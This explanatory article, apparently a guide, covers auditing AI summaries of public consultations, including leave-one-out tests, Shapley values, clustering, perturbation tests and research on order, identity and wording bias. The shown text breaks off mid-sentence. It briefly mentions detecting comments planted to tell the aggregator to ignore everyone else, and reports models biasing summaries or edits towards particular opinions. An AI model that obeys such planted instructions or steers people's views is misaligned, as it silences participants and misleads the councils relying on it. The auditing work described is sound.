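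In a group of 1,000 with the same proportions, 800 people are at +1 and 200 are at −1. The average is still 0.6, but removing one dissenter raises it only to 601/999, or about 0.6016.

| Person removed | Shift | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenter among 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Majority member among 5 | 0.1 | 72 |
| Dissenter among 1,000 | 0.0016 | about 280,000 |
| Majority member among 1,000 | 0.0004 | about 4.5 million |

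The shift caused by leaving one person out is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so the number of runs needed to test for it grows with the square of the group's size. With ten times as many participants, testing just one of them takes about a hundred times as many runs.

Too few runs can leave even a carefully designed study without a firm result. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) used five runs per statement to look for identity bias among models that evaluate statements together. The standard deviation between runs was roughly 40% to 90% of the average, and no effect reached two standard errors. The paper therefore presents its results as indications of direction and rough size.

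When the auditor compares whole texts instead of scores, a permutation test can take the place of the formula. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one that works with any model and any change to its input. Applied to Dora, it would go like this:

1. Run the aggregator k times with her comment and k times without it.
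2. Compute the similarity of every pair of summaries written with her comment, and of every pair with one summary from each condition.
3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle the 2k summaries, divide them at random into two groups of k and measure the difference again. Repeat this many times.

If the comment had no effect, the real division should look like any random one. If 19 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999) = 0.02. The shuffles reuse existing summaries, so they require no more model runs. But three runs per condition would rarely be enough. There are only 20 ways to divide six summaries into two labelled groups of three, so the p-value could hardly fall below 0.05.

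A high p-value means that the test detected no shift in meaning that the chosen similarity score could measure. Dora may still have influenced the summary, and the result is only weak evidence against this if there were few runs or the score is crude.

Very large numbers of runs create the opposite problem, because they reveal real differences that nobody would care about. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher" with full stops. With 168,700 runs of each version, the share of "yes" answers was about 87% for one and 95% for the other, and the p-value was practically zero. An auditor who ran an aggregator 280,000 times might likewise detect only the effect of making the prompt one line shorter.

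Acharyya and colleagues suggest comparing the changed prompt's results with those of several trivial variants of the original prompt. The change counts only if its results differ from those of every variant by more than a set threshold. For a group summary, the trivial variants could include the same comments with different line breaks or numbering. Dora's removal would count only if the summaries without her comment differed clearly from those of every variant.

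Each result also applies only to the aggregator that the auditor tested. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models sorted 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to join a federal food aid programme. All four identified support or opposition with 93% to 96% accuracy on a sample labelled by people. But the average number of different themes ranged from 137 to 237 depending on the model, and the lists of themes differed more between models than between prompts given to the same model. Some of this was probably because the models used different words for the same theme, since the comparison used the exact wording of the labels. Still, if the council switched models, the measurement of Emil's influence on the summary's stance might well remain valid, while Dora's influence on its content would need a new test.

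### Removing a whole group

In a large consultation, the practical way to get above the noise floor is to remove many people at once. If the auditor removes all 200 dissenters from the group of 1,000, the average moves from 0.6 to 1, a shift of 0.4 that takes five runs per condition to detect.

Smaller groups need more runs but can still be tested. Suppose the 100 disabled residents among the 5,000 who replied to the council are at −1, while the others average 0.6. Removing all 100 would move the summary by 0.02 × 1.6 = 0.032, and detecting that shift would take about 700 runs per condition at the same noise level. Detecting the effect of removing just one of them would take about seven million.

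A group's influence can differ from the sum of its members' influences. Removing each of the 200 dissenters alone, with everyone else kept in, gives shifts that add up to 200 × 0.0016 = 0.32, while removing them all together gives a shift of 0.4. The totals differ because each person's share grows as the group shrinks. Removing the last dissenter from a group of 801 people would cause a shift of 0.0025 instead of 0.0016. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a similar pattern in training data, where a set of related examples generally has more influence than the sum of the examples' individual influences.

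The auditor should also remove 100 randomly chosen residents for comparison, because any large deletion shortens the input, and that alone may change the summary.

Removing a whole group at once doesn't show which of its members influenced the summary. Suppose the summary mentions drop-off points only because one of 100 disabled residents wrote a long, detailed letter, and the model ignored the other 99. Removing all 100 would delete the mention, just as it would if the model had used every comment. A group test can also fail to show whether the group had any influence. If residents over 65 are split 80 to 20 like everyone else, removing all of them leaves the average at 0.6, whether the aggregator read their comments or discarded them.

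The auditor also has to choose the groups. Dora might belong to the supporters, the women or the residents of a certain district, but an auditor would define a group of "people who thought of ambulances" only after noticing her comment.

Testing random subsets is a compromise between testing individuals and testing groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Feldman and Zhang that trains many models, each on a random subset of about 70% of the data, and compares the average result of the models trained with a given example to the average of those trained without it. An auditor could run an aggregator on random subsets of comments in the same way, so that every run provides information about every participant. In the invented group of 1,000, about 330,000 runs would be enough to test all 200 dissenters, whereas the ordinary method needs 280,000 runs for each dissenter. Even 330,000 runs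 is far too many for most councils.

### When two people make the same point

The main weakness of leave-one-out tests is that they can miss the influence of participants who make the same point, and more runs can't fix this. Suppose another resident, Fay, also mentions the ambulances. If the auditor removes either Dora's comment or Fay's, the aggregator still has the other one, and the sentence about the clinic stays in the summary. Each woman appears to have no influence, yet the sentence would disappear if the auditor removed both comments.

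Ye and Yoganarasimhan give a similar example with three documents. A and B have the same valuable content, and C adds nothing. Leave-one-out assigns zero to all three. Anyone who discarded both A and B for that reason would lose the entire value of the summary.

Randomness in the summaries reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each comment about ambulances independently has an 80% chance of getting the point into the summary. The chance is 1 − 0.2² = 96% with both comments and 80% without Dora's. Dora and Fay therefore each have a leave-one-out influence of 16 percentage points, even though together they account for all 96.

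The averaging example didn't have this problem, because each repetition of a view moves an average a little further. A claim is either in the summary or not, and once one comment has put it there, others can't add it again. This makes leave-one-out influence a perverse measure of importance, because the more people make a point, the less influence each appears to have. Amir, Beth and Carl may all score zero even though the summary opens with the reason they gave.

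The model's own knowledge can hide influence in the same way, because the model might have mentioned ambulances anyway. Abbas and colleagues studied this in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They replaced a fact in the documents, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. If the model still gave the original fact, it had relied on its own knowledge. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model.

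They then checked whether leave-one-out scores could distinguish claims the model drew from memory from claims it drew from the documents. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67. The researchers' explanation is that a model can often produce the same answer from its remaining sources or from memory, so removing one document makes little difference wherever the answer came from. They tested fairly small models on factual questions, and results may differ for summaries of opinions. But the explanation applies to any text a model could have written without a particular source.

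An influence of zero for Dora is ambiguous. The aggregator may have left out her point, Fay may have made the same point, or the model may have added it regardless of the comments. The auditor starts with a coverage check. If the summary doesn't mention ambulances, Dora's point was lost. If it does, the auditor can remove every comment that makes the point and run the aggregator again. If the sentence about ambulances remains, the model can produce it without those comments. If it disappears, Dora's and Fay's comments caused it together, and the Shapley value can divide the credit between them by averaging each person's effect over all the orders in which the group could be assembled.

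## Dividing credit among contributors who overlap

Leave-one-out tests give Dora and Fay no credit for the ambulances, which they both mentioned. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit between them. If the participants join the group one at a time, each gets credit for whatever changes when they join. A person's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible joining orders.

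The calculation needs a value function v, which assigns a number to the summary of any subset of the participants. Here v could be 1 if the summary mentions ambulances and 0 if it doesn't. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies the method to language models, gives the formula as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out person i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

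Dora joins before Fay in half of the orders. Whichever of the two joins first brings in the sentence about ambulances and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2 and everyone else gets zero.

Suppose that the aggregator mentions a point only if at least two people make it, and that Amir, Beth and Carl all mention the walk to school. The point enters the summary when the second of them joins. Each is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Leave-one-out again gives all three zero, because the remaining two are enough. If the point needed all three, leave-one-out would over-credit them instead, giving each full credit for a total of three for one sentence. The Shapley value would still be 1/3 each.

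The method also works with probabilities. If each comment about ambulances has an 80% chance of getting the point into the summary, whoever joins first adds 80 percentage points and the other adds 16. Averaging the two orders gives Dora and Fay 48 points each, compared with 16 each under leave-one-out.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. The credits add up to the value of the full group's summary (efficiency). Two people who would make the same difference to every group get the same credit (symmetry), and someone who never makes a difference gets none (null player). If one value function is the sum of two others, each person's credit under it is the sum of their credits under the other two (additivity).

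Efficiency needs a starting point, which is the summary the model would write with no comments. Suppose that summary would mention ambulances 30% of the time. Either Dora's or Fay's comment alone raises this to 86%, and both together raise it to 97.2%, so Dora and Fay deserve 33.6 points each. An auditor who assumed a starting point of zero would give them 48.6 each, crediting them for mentions the model would have made without them. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) subtracts the value of the answer without sources. Ye and Yoganarasimhan set that value to zero by convention.

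### The choice of value function

The axioms don't specify what v should measure. Suppose Emil's comment raises a judge's rating of the summary's quality by one point, adds the sentence about his trade, and lowers his neighbours' average endorsement by half a point, whoever else takes part. His Shapley value is +1 for quality, full credit for one sentence for content, and −0.5 for his neighbours' endorsement. All three are correct, but a council that computed only the last would conclude that he had made the summary worse.

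*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) examines how to pay publishers whose work appears in AI answers. It proves that an equal split is the Shapley value of one game, and that a rule rewarding whoever first reported the information is the Shapley value of another. People who disagree about who should be paid can therefore both cite the Shapley value in support.

The axioms also don't amount to political equality. Symmetry guarantees equal credit only to people whose comments have the same effect. The aggregator that averages five positions gives everyone equal weight, but with Emil at −1, his four neighbours at +1 and an empty summary at 0, the Shapley values are −0.71 for Emil and +0.33 for each neighbour. Unequal Shapley values, like unequal leave-one-out scores, therefore don't establish unfair treatment.

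*Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) compares the Shapley values of two groups in a mathematical model of opinion formation and interprets a large difference as evidence that one group dominates the consensus. But the difference can also be large if two equally influential groups hold opposite opinions, because their Shapley values then have opposite signs.

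According to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), a contributor's value in a large group depends on how much they contribute, how their contribution differs from the rest in ways that affect v, and how the formula averages over group sizes. Under plain averaging, which gives every group size equal weight, one of the 200 dissenters among 1,000 residents has a leave-one-out influence of 0.0016 but a Shapley value of about 0.011 in magnitude, seven times as much. The Shapley value is larger because the average includes groups of two or three, in which one person has a large effect. Much of a dissenter's credit thus comes from summaries of tiny groups that the council would never publish.

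If v records only whether a point appears, the total credit for it is the same whether three people made it or 1,000 did. Ye and Yoganarasimhan see this as an advantage, because each copy of the same information gets less credit. But this doesn't stop people from flooding a consultation. If someone submitted nine copies of Fay's comment in place of one, Dora's credit would fall from 1/2 to 1/10 and the copies would get the other 9/10.

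### Valuing the reviews behind a summary

Ye and Yoganarasimhan wanted a fair way to pay the writers of documents that AI systems summarise, and they describe the Shapley value as one of several views of fairness. They chose 24 Amazon products and wrote two questions about each, such as "How is the quality of the wireless controller?" For each question, they used embeddings to find the eight most relevant reviews, and GPT-4o summarised every non-empty subset of them, which takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 summaries. GPT-4o also scored each summary from 0 to 10 for how fully and clearly it described the product. They used the average of four such scores as the value function.

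The credits for the eight reviews of the controller added up to 9. The highest, 1.83, went to a reviewer who said that this controller worked, unlike others. The lowest, 0.17, went to one who mostly wrote about fast shipping and a grandson's Christmas present.

Exact values cost about $1.30 per question. Each additional review doubles the number of summaries, so 20 reviews would need more than a million, at a cost of over $5,000 even if the price per summary stayed the same. The researchers therefore developed an approximation called Cluster Shapley:

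1. A model extracts what each review says about the question, and an embedding model computes an embedding of each extract.
2. The algorithm groups the reviews so that no two in a cluster are further apart than a chosen limit, as measured by their embeddings. A standard clustering method can chain reviews together, putting A with C because both are close to B. If that happens, the algorithm shrinks its search radius by 5% and tries again.
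3. It joins the reviews in each cluster into one long document and computes exact Shapley values for the clusters, as if each were a single participant.
4. It splits each cluster's credit equally among its members.

With a limit of 0.05, the controller's eight reviews formed six clusters, which reduced the number of summaries from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the price but said little about quality were in the same cluster. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and the approximation gave both 0.58.

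The researchers compared the results for all 48 questions with those from two simple rules. One splits credit equally, and the other divides it in proportion to each review's similarity to the question.

| Method | Average error in points | Average error in % | Cost relative to exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.328 | 158% | Almost none |
| Split by relevance | 0.337 | 32% | Almost none |
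| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.70 | 0.231 | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.20 | 0.091 | 12% | 60% |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.01 | 0.038 | 7% | 77% |

The 158% figure looks worse than it is, because the equal split and the relevance rule are almost equally far off in points. Percentages exaggerate errors on reviews that are worth almost nothing. For the controller, an equal split gives every review 1.125 points. The researchers' formula, which adds 0.1 to the denominator, puts the error at 37% for the most valuable review and 354% for the one about the grandson. An equal split does badly mainly because it gives too much credit to reviews like the one about the grandson.

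Cluster Shapley was also more accurate than three standard approximations when few summaries were allowed, with an average error of around 0.2 points compared with more than 0.4 for the others. This advantage disappeared above about 150 summaries per question.

Even the exact values are less reliable than they sound, because they rest on a single summary of each subset. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a smaller model as the summariser, and had a third model score both sets of summaries, the credits changed by an average of 0.42 points (the median across questions was 0.28). That average is larger than the average error from splitting the credit equally instead of using the Shapley value. Some of the change was probably random variation between runs. Changing the judge mattered less. The credits based on GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.915 with those based on Claude's.

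### When a rare point lands in a common cluster

Clustering is riskier for a consultation than for product reviews. Suppose Dora, like Amir, Beth and Carl, wrote that closing Mill Street would make the walk to school safer, but added a clause about ambulances. Her embedding could easily be close enough to theirs to put all four in one cluster.

If the value function counts the claims in the summary, the four each get 1/4 credit for the walk to school, and Dora alone gets 1 for the ambulances. Her exact Shapley value is therefore 1.25, and each of the others has 0.25. Cluster Shapley divides the cluster's total of 2 equally, so everyone gets 0.5, which is less than half of Dora's exact value and double that of each of the others.

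If the aggregator ignored Dora's clause, the cluster would earn only 1 point and each member would get 0.25. Dora's score equals Amir's in both cases because the last step divides the cluster's points equally among its members. An audit that uses this method therefore can't detect when the aggregator treats two members of a cluster differently, which is what a semantic minority needs it to detect.

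People with a minority stance can fare even worse, because embeddings may place opposite opinions close together. If all five residents fell into one cluster, each would receive 0.12, an equal share of the averaging aggregator's 0.6. Emil, whose exact value is −0.71, would get credit for moving the summary towards the closure he opposes.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan prove that the error is limited if reviews with similar embeddings have similar effects, and if joining them into one document doesn't change their combined value much. They tested the first condition on pairs of reviews up to 0.4 apart, and in more than 95% of cases the difference in effects was at most 2.5 times the distance between the reviews. They attribute the exceptions to randomness in the scoring, which is plausible for short reviews of a hair brush. In a consultation, however, some exceptions would come from people like Dora,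 whose one unusual clause hardly changes the embedding but adds a sentence to the summary.

An auditor could reduce the danger by checking that all members of a cluster make the same claims and take the same side, and by moving anyone who doesn't into a separate cluster. However, each extra cluster doubles the number of summaries required.

### Estimating influence from random omissions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is designed to find which parts of a model's input led to a particular sentence. It avoids the doubling by learning from a small random sample of subsets. For the sentence about ambulances, the auditor would delete comments at random, giving each a 50% chance of staying, and compute how likely the model would be to write the same sentence from the rest. After repeating this a number of times, the auditor would fit a linear model that predicts this likelihood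 from which comments were present. Each comment's score is its weight in the linear model.

Two details make this efficient. The linear model predicts log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the probability p, because p can't go below 0 or above 1. The fitting procedure also pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for any one sentence. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

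The researchers tested ContextCite with two small open models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 deletions, it identified the sources whose removal mattered as well as or better than leave-one-out, embedding similarity and two methods based on the models' internals. When someone had planted an instruction to the model in the input, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A council could use it to look for comments that tell the model to ignore everyone else.

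Deleting half of the comments at random doesn't work well when many people make the same point. In a simplified version that directly predicts whether a sentence appears in the summary, without pushing weights to zero, a person's weight is the difference between how often the sentence appears with their comments and how often it appears without them.

| Who is needed for the point to appear | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Weight from random halves |
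|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two supporters | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any two of three supporters | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Any one of ten supporters | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

With ten supporters, each one affects the summary only if the other nine are all missing, which happens in one of 512 random halves. An auditor using 32 deletions would probably never see this case, so all ten would appear to have no influence. The Shapley value avoids this by giving small groups as much weight as large ones, which is also why it inflated the lone dissenter's credit.

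Another approach is to look for interactions, meaning effects that depend on a combination of inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for them among about 1,000 inputs, where earlier methods could handle only about 20. It reproduced models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input a single score. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also looks for interactions but needs fewer model runs. An audit could use interactions to identify overlapping comments. If removing Dora and Fay together has a much larger effect than their separate removals suggest, their comments are substitutes.

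### Faster leave-one-out tests

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up the version of leave-one-out that measures how much less likely the original text becomes. It stores calculations that different runs have in common. It removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It also uses a small model to estimate the influences in a large one from the same family. Together, these shortcuts can make the test more than 300 times faster.

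The shortcuts worked well on questions about documents. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects, and scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. But a faster leave-one-out test still gives Dora and Fay zero, and testing in batches can make the problem worse. If their comments are in different batches, removing either batch leaves the ambulances in the summary, so the auditor may discard both batches without testing anyone in them individually.

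Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of runs further:

- *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results so far to choose which subset to test next, instead of choosing at random.
- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to estimate influence from a model's attention weights, which record how strongly each new word draws on earlier ones. This takes less than half the time of a single pass through the model.
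- *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all leave-one-out values at once, with a guarantee that holds under a stability assumption.
- *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence backwards through several turns of a conversation. Adding this step to ContextCite improved every measure of accuracy for all four models tested. It could help with systems in which participants criticise a draft and the model revises it.

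For closed models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a small local model, with 181 million parameters, to estimate which sentences of a prompt mattered. It is doubtful whether such substitutes can be trusted. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared pairs of models on yes-or-no questions and found that every pair agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the agreement score fell from 0.451 to 0.168. Liu and colleagues got better results with models from the same family, but the developer of a closed model may not offer a small open version.

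### Citations and similar wording

Many AI summaries already cite their sources, but these citations don't reliably show who influenced what. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. A source can do one without the other. For example, if the model misreads Emil's fear of losing "half my Saturday trade" and writes that shops have already lost half their trade, Emil's comment caused the sentence, but no comment supports it.

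The opposite case is a citation that supports a sentence without having caused it. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a model names the capital of Germany from memory and then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but deleting the document wouldn't change the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was of this kind on questions based on Wikipedia. Training models by rewarding correct answers did not reduce the rate.

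Citations can also reflect the prompt. Ye and Yoganarasimhan told GPT-4o to cite every review and to list the irrelevant ones by number as irrelevant, so being cited in those summaries was not a sign of influence. And if a summary cites Dora for the ambulances but not Fay, the model may just have been giving one example.

Similar wording is no better as evidence. ContextCite outperformed embedding similarity, which can't show whether the model used Dora's comment, Fay's or neither. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. Every classifier did worse on unrelated passages that happened to contain the exact words of the answer. More encouragingly for contributors, when both the text and the model's memory could have supplied the answer, the models relied on the text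 87.1% of the time.

Support can still be worth measuring, and MaxShapley measures it without generating new summaries. A model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources is its highest support score on each point, summed over all the points. If Dora's comment scores 0.9 on the point about ambulances and Fay's scores 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and Dora gets the remaining 0.3, so Dora receives 0.6 in total and Fay receives 0.3. Computing the exact Shapley values takes only sorting and addition.

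Patel and colleagues tested this method on 295 questions with six sources each. On one dataset, the method's choice of relevant sources scored 0.88 out of 1 for agreement with human labels and used 5.4% of the tokens that the full calculation needed. Scoring individual points also avoids a weakness of scoring whole answers. In their example, a model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that human readers considered equivalent. One model still identified relevant sources better when they came first, so the researchers shuffled the sources before each call.

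However, MaxShapley gives credit for coverage, not influence. If the aggregator never used Dora's comment and mentioned ambulances from its own knowledge, she would still get 0.6. If it left ambulances out, her comment would have no key point to support, so she would get no credit for raising them, however good the point was.

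## Changing a contribution instead of removing it

Leave-one-out tests and Shapley values measure how much a comment mattered, but not why. If the summary omits Dora's ambulances, the aggregator may have treated the point as minor, or it may have passed over her comment because she wrote in dialect or because it came last in the file. A perturbation test can separate these explanations. The auditor keeps every contribution, changes one feature, such as the wording of a comment or the order of the list, and compares the new summaries with the old ones. The auditor runs each version several times to check whether any difference exceeds the noise floor.

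| What the auditor changes | What should happen to the summary | Fault the test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| A participant's stance | It moves the same way, equally far for either side | The aggregator ignores someone or favours one side |
| The wording, with the meaning kept | Nothing | It rewards length, polish or standard English |
| The stated author | Nothing, unless the author's identity bears on the point | It discriminates |
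| The order of the contributions | Nothing | It favours whoever comes first |
| The number of copies | Nothing, if one person sent them all | One person can count as several |

### Reversing a stance

The auditor could reverse Emil's stance by replacing his fear of losing Saturday trade with a hope of gaining it. His stance then goes from −1 to +1, and since plain averaging gives him a weight of one fifth, the summary moves by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Reversing Amir's comment also moves it by 0.4, in the other direction. Unlike removal, reversal produces equal shifts for their equal weights, because both stances change by the same amount. It also makes Amir's influence easier to detect, requiring five runs per condition instead of 72.

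The auditor can also reverse every participant's position at once. Suppose an aggregator describes 70 supporters and 30 opponents as "broad support". If it describes 30 supporters and 70 opponents as "mixed views" instead of "broad opposition", it treats the two sides differently. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment of either kind on group summaries.

Strengthening a stance is a subtler change. If Emil writes that the closure will destroy his shop, the summary may reasonably report a stronger objection, but it shouldn't suggest that more people object.

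### Rewriting a comment without changing its meaning

The auditor writes several versions of Dora's comment that all make the same point. One might be padded, one full of spelling mistakes, one hedged with "I may be wrong, but", and others written in dialect or Polish. A person should check each version, because a rewrite that lost part of the meaning would make a fair aggregator look biased.

Spelling and grammar seem to matter little. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, took 182 comments on two American environmental rules and inserted 2 to 2.5 errors per 100 words into the less well written half. The summaries from eight models hardly changed. But the models summarised each comment on its own. Errors might still reduce a comment's influence in a group summary, where comments share limited space.

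The evidence on length is only correlational. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, had 11 models summarise sets of about ten passages from opinion articles. Most models took slightly more distinctive words from longer passages, but those passages may have contained more of them. Length could also matter when a system predicts votes on drafts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* used 42 people's written opinions on abortion to predict how they would rate statements, and the predictions tended to improve as the model saw more of each opinion. Predicted votes may therefore be less accurate for people who write only one line.

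No controlled study seems to have tested whether rewriting a contribution in another dialect or language, or adding hedging to it, changes how a group summary covers it. However, an audit of a Canadian consultation found a link between writing style and coverage.

### Changing only the author

Kim and colleagues ran the largest identity test so far on public comments. They removed all clues to who wrote each comment, then added a signature and an opening line with a name and an occupation. They used sixteen names that suggested different races and genders, and paired each with two jobs that have no obvious connection to the rules, financial analyst and street vendor. They collected over 106,000 summaries from eight models, using all 32 identities and versions of the comments with and without errors.

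Gender made no difference. Race had no consistent effect, and the results depended heavily on the particular name. Three of the four Asian names changed the summaries more than average, but Hung Nguyen did not. With so few names, the study could have missed a real pattern.

Occupation had a small effect in every model. Summaries of the street vendor's comments were about 1% less similar to the original and 0.7 school grades easier to read, and their tone was slightly more positive. The loss of similarity ranged from roughly 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's.

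Part of this effect could come from the measurements. The readability formula adds 11.8 times the number of syllables per word, and "street vendor" has three syllables fewer than "financial analyst". If a 50-word summary mentions the author's job once, the shorter job title lowers the grade by 11.8 × 3/50, or about 0.7. Mentioning a street vendor might also move a summary's embedding further from a comment about emissions. But these effects wouldn't explain the worst cases. One model summarised a comment in detail when it had no author, but when the same text came from a street vendor, the model wrote only "No further substantive feedback was provided".

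The abstract *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* reports much stronger bias from initial tests in a project with 10,000 federal comments. The models averaged below 0.5 on the project's own index, where 1 means neutral treatment. In one example, phrases like "She urges" appeared only for women. Such phrases are expected when a model is told that the author is a woman, and they don't show that her argument got less attention. The null result from Kim and colleagues is better evidence on gender.

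The result can depend on which identity cue is changed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) analysed 14.8 million requests for advice and found that different cues for the same identity had only partly overlapping effects. A council that wanted to know whether its aggregator disadvantaged immigrants would need to test names, explicit statements and ways of writing.

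### Changing the order

Testing every order of five comments would take 120 versions, but five are enough to put each resident's comment in each position once. The auditor moves the first comment to the end, runs the aggregator, and repeats.

*Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024) tested how the order of tweets affects summaries, using 25 sets of 90 tweets. Each set had 30 tweets in African-American English, 30 in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Seven models summarised each set four times, once with the tweets shuffled and once with each group at the front. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each summary and each group's tweets. The table shows the gap between the most and least similar groups.

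| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of all seven | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, the group placed first had the highest similarity, and shuffling the order removed most of the gap. Standard measures of text quality barely changed with the order, so a council that checked only quality would not have noticed the effect.

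Claude 3 Opus differed from the average because its summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets in every order, including the shuffled one. Shuffling can't correct a preference that doesn't depend on position. But this similarity may not reflect a preference, because a summary in standard English will resemble tweets in standard English even if it covers all three groups equally.

Order effects also appear in later work. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries of three articles matched the first article most closely, and position explained about 7% of the variation in similarity for supportive and neutral articles. Deas and McKeown found that all their models drew most on the first passage. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the least affected by position, but they were still more affected than the people who wrote the reference summaries.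 However, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of position for two newer models summarizing 500 or 1,000 comments. It is unclear whether the newer models or the longer lists explain this.

Reordering the inputs can change a summary's conclusion. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) put the inputs to medical reviews in 100 random orders and found that the same evidence could produce opposite reports on whether a treatment had a significant effect. The models it tested are old, but the design is worth copying. An auditor should also rerun one fixed order 100 times, to learn how often the conclusion reverses without any reordering.

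### Submitting a comment twice

Under plain averaging, one extra copy of Emil's comment moves the Mill Street summary from 0.6 to (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. The auditor can test a real aggregator first with exact copies, then with paraphrases under different names, which are harder to filter out.

How copies should count depends on who sent them. If Emil sent ten, they should count once. If ten shopkeepers signed the same letter, all ten should count in a report of how many people hold each view, but a list of arguments needs the letter only once. The text doesn't show which case it is, so the aggregator can pass this test only if someone has verified who sent the copies. This question arises in practice even without mass automated submissions. Of the 9,438 comments Kim and colleagues collected, 6,923 were exact copies or close variants of others.

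No experiment seems to have measured how duplicates affect AI group summaries, but people resist repetition fairly well. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) showed participants real comments about a photograph of a dress whose colours people disagreed about, repeated some comments up to six times, and paid them for accurate answers. Even after six repetitions, participants overcounted by only about one comment on average. A language model might do better or much worse.

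### How much of the summary comes from the model

All five tests change what people contributed. The auditor can instead remove all the contributions to find out what the model adds. The aggregator gets its usual instructions and the council's question, but no comments. If it doesn't produce a summary, the auditor can supply comments with no opinion in them, such as "I have read the proposal". Any claims that still appear, perhaps about safer streets and worried shopkeepers, are ones the model can produce without input from residents.

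This test can overstate the model's share, because residents often say what one would expect. Swapping in another group's comments gives a better estimate. Suppose the Mill Street summary contains ten claims, and six of them reappear when the aggregator gets comments from another town about a similar closure. If people in that town made four of those six points, the other two must have come from the model or its instructions, and would probably have appeared in the Mill Street summary whatever the residents had written.

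The choice of model is part of this share, since different models list different themes for the same comments. When Najera and colleagues gave every model the same expert list of 17 categories, the disagreement shrank, but they argue that the shared list only hides the disagreement, because the models can no longer come up with their own themes.

A model's instructions also affect how it treats comments. Chicago Booth's *Banking on Climate* describes an experiment in which models played a role while accepting or rejecting public comments. Models told to protect the wealth of the richest 1%, or to act as Republicans, disfavoured comments supporting climate action, while models told to act as Democrats favoured them. Few councils would write such a prompt, but a milder phrase could have a milder effect. An auditor can check for this by changing the instructions while keeping the comments the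 same.

### A small bias repeated many times

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model's bias enters many people's messages. They asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers measured bias as the change in score.

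All the models shifted opinions in consistent directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Google's Gemma 3, the model examined most closely, made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the effect may be a general tendency towards positive wording. The opinions that models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41), and on atheism they predicted the wrong direction. Asking an aggregator's model what it thinks of street closures is therefore a poor substitute for testing its summaries.

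The researchers then added the bias to a standard model of how opinions spread through a network:

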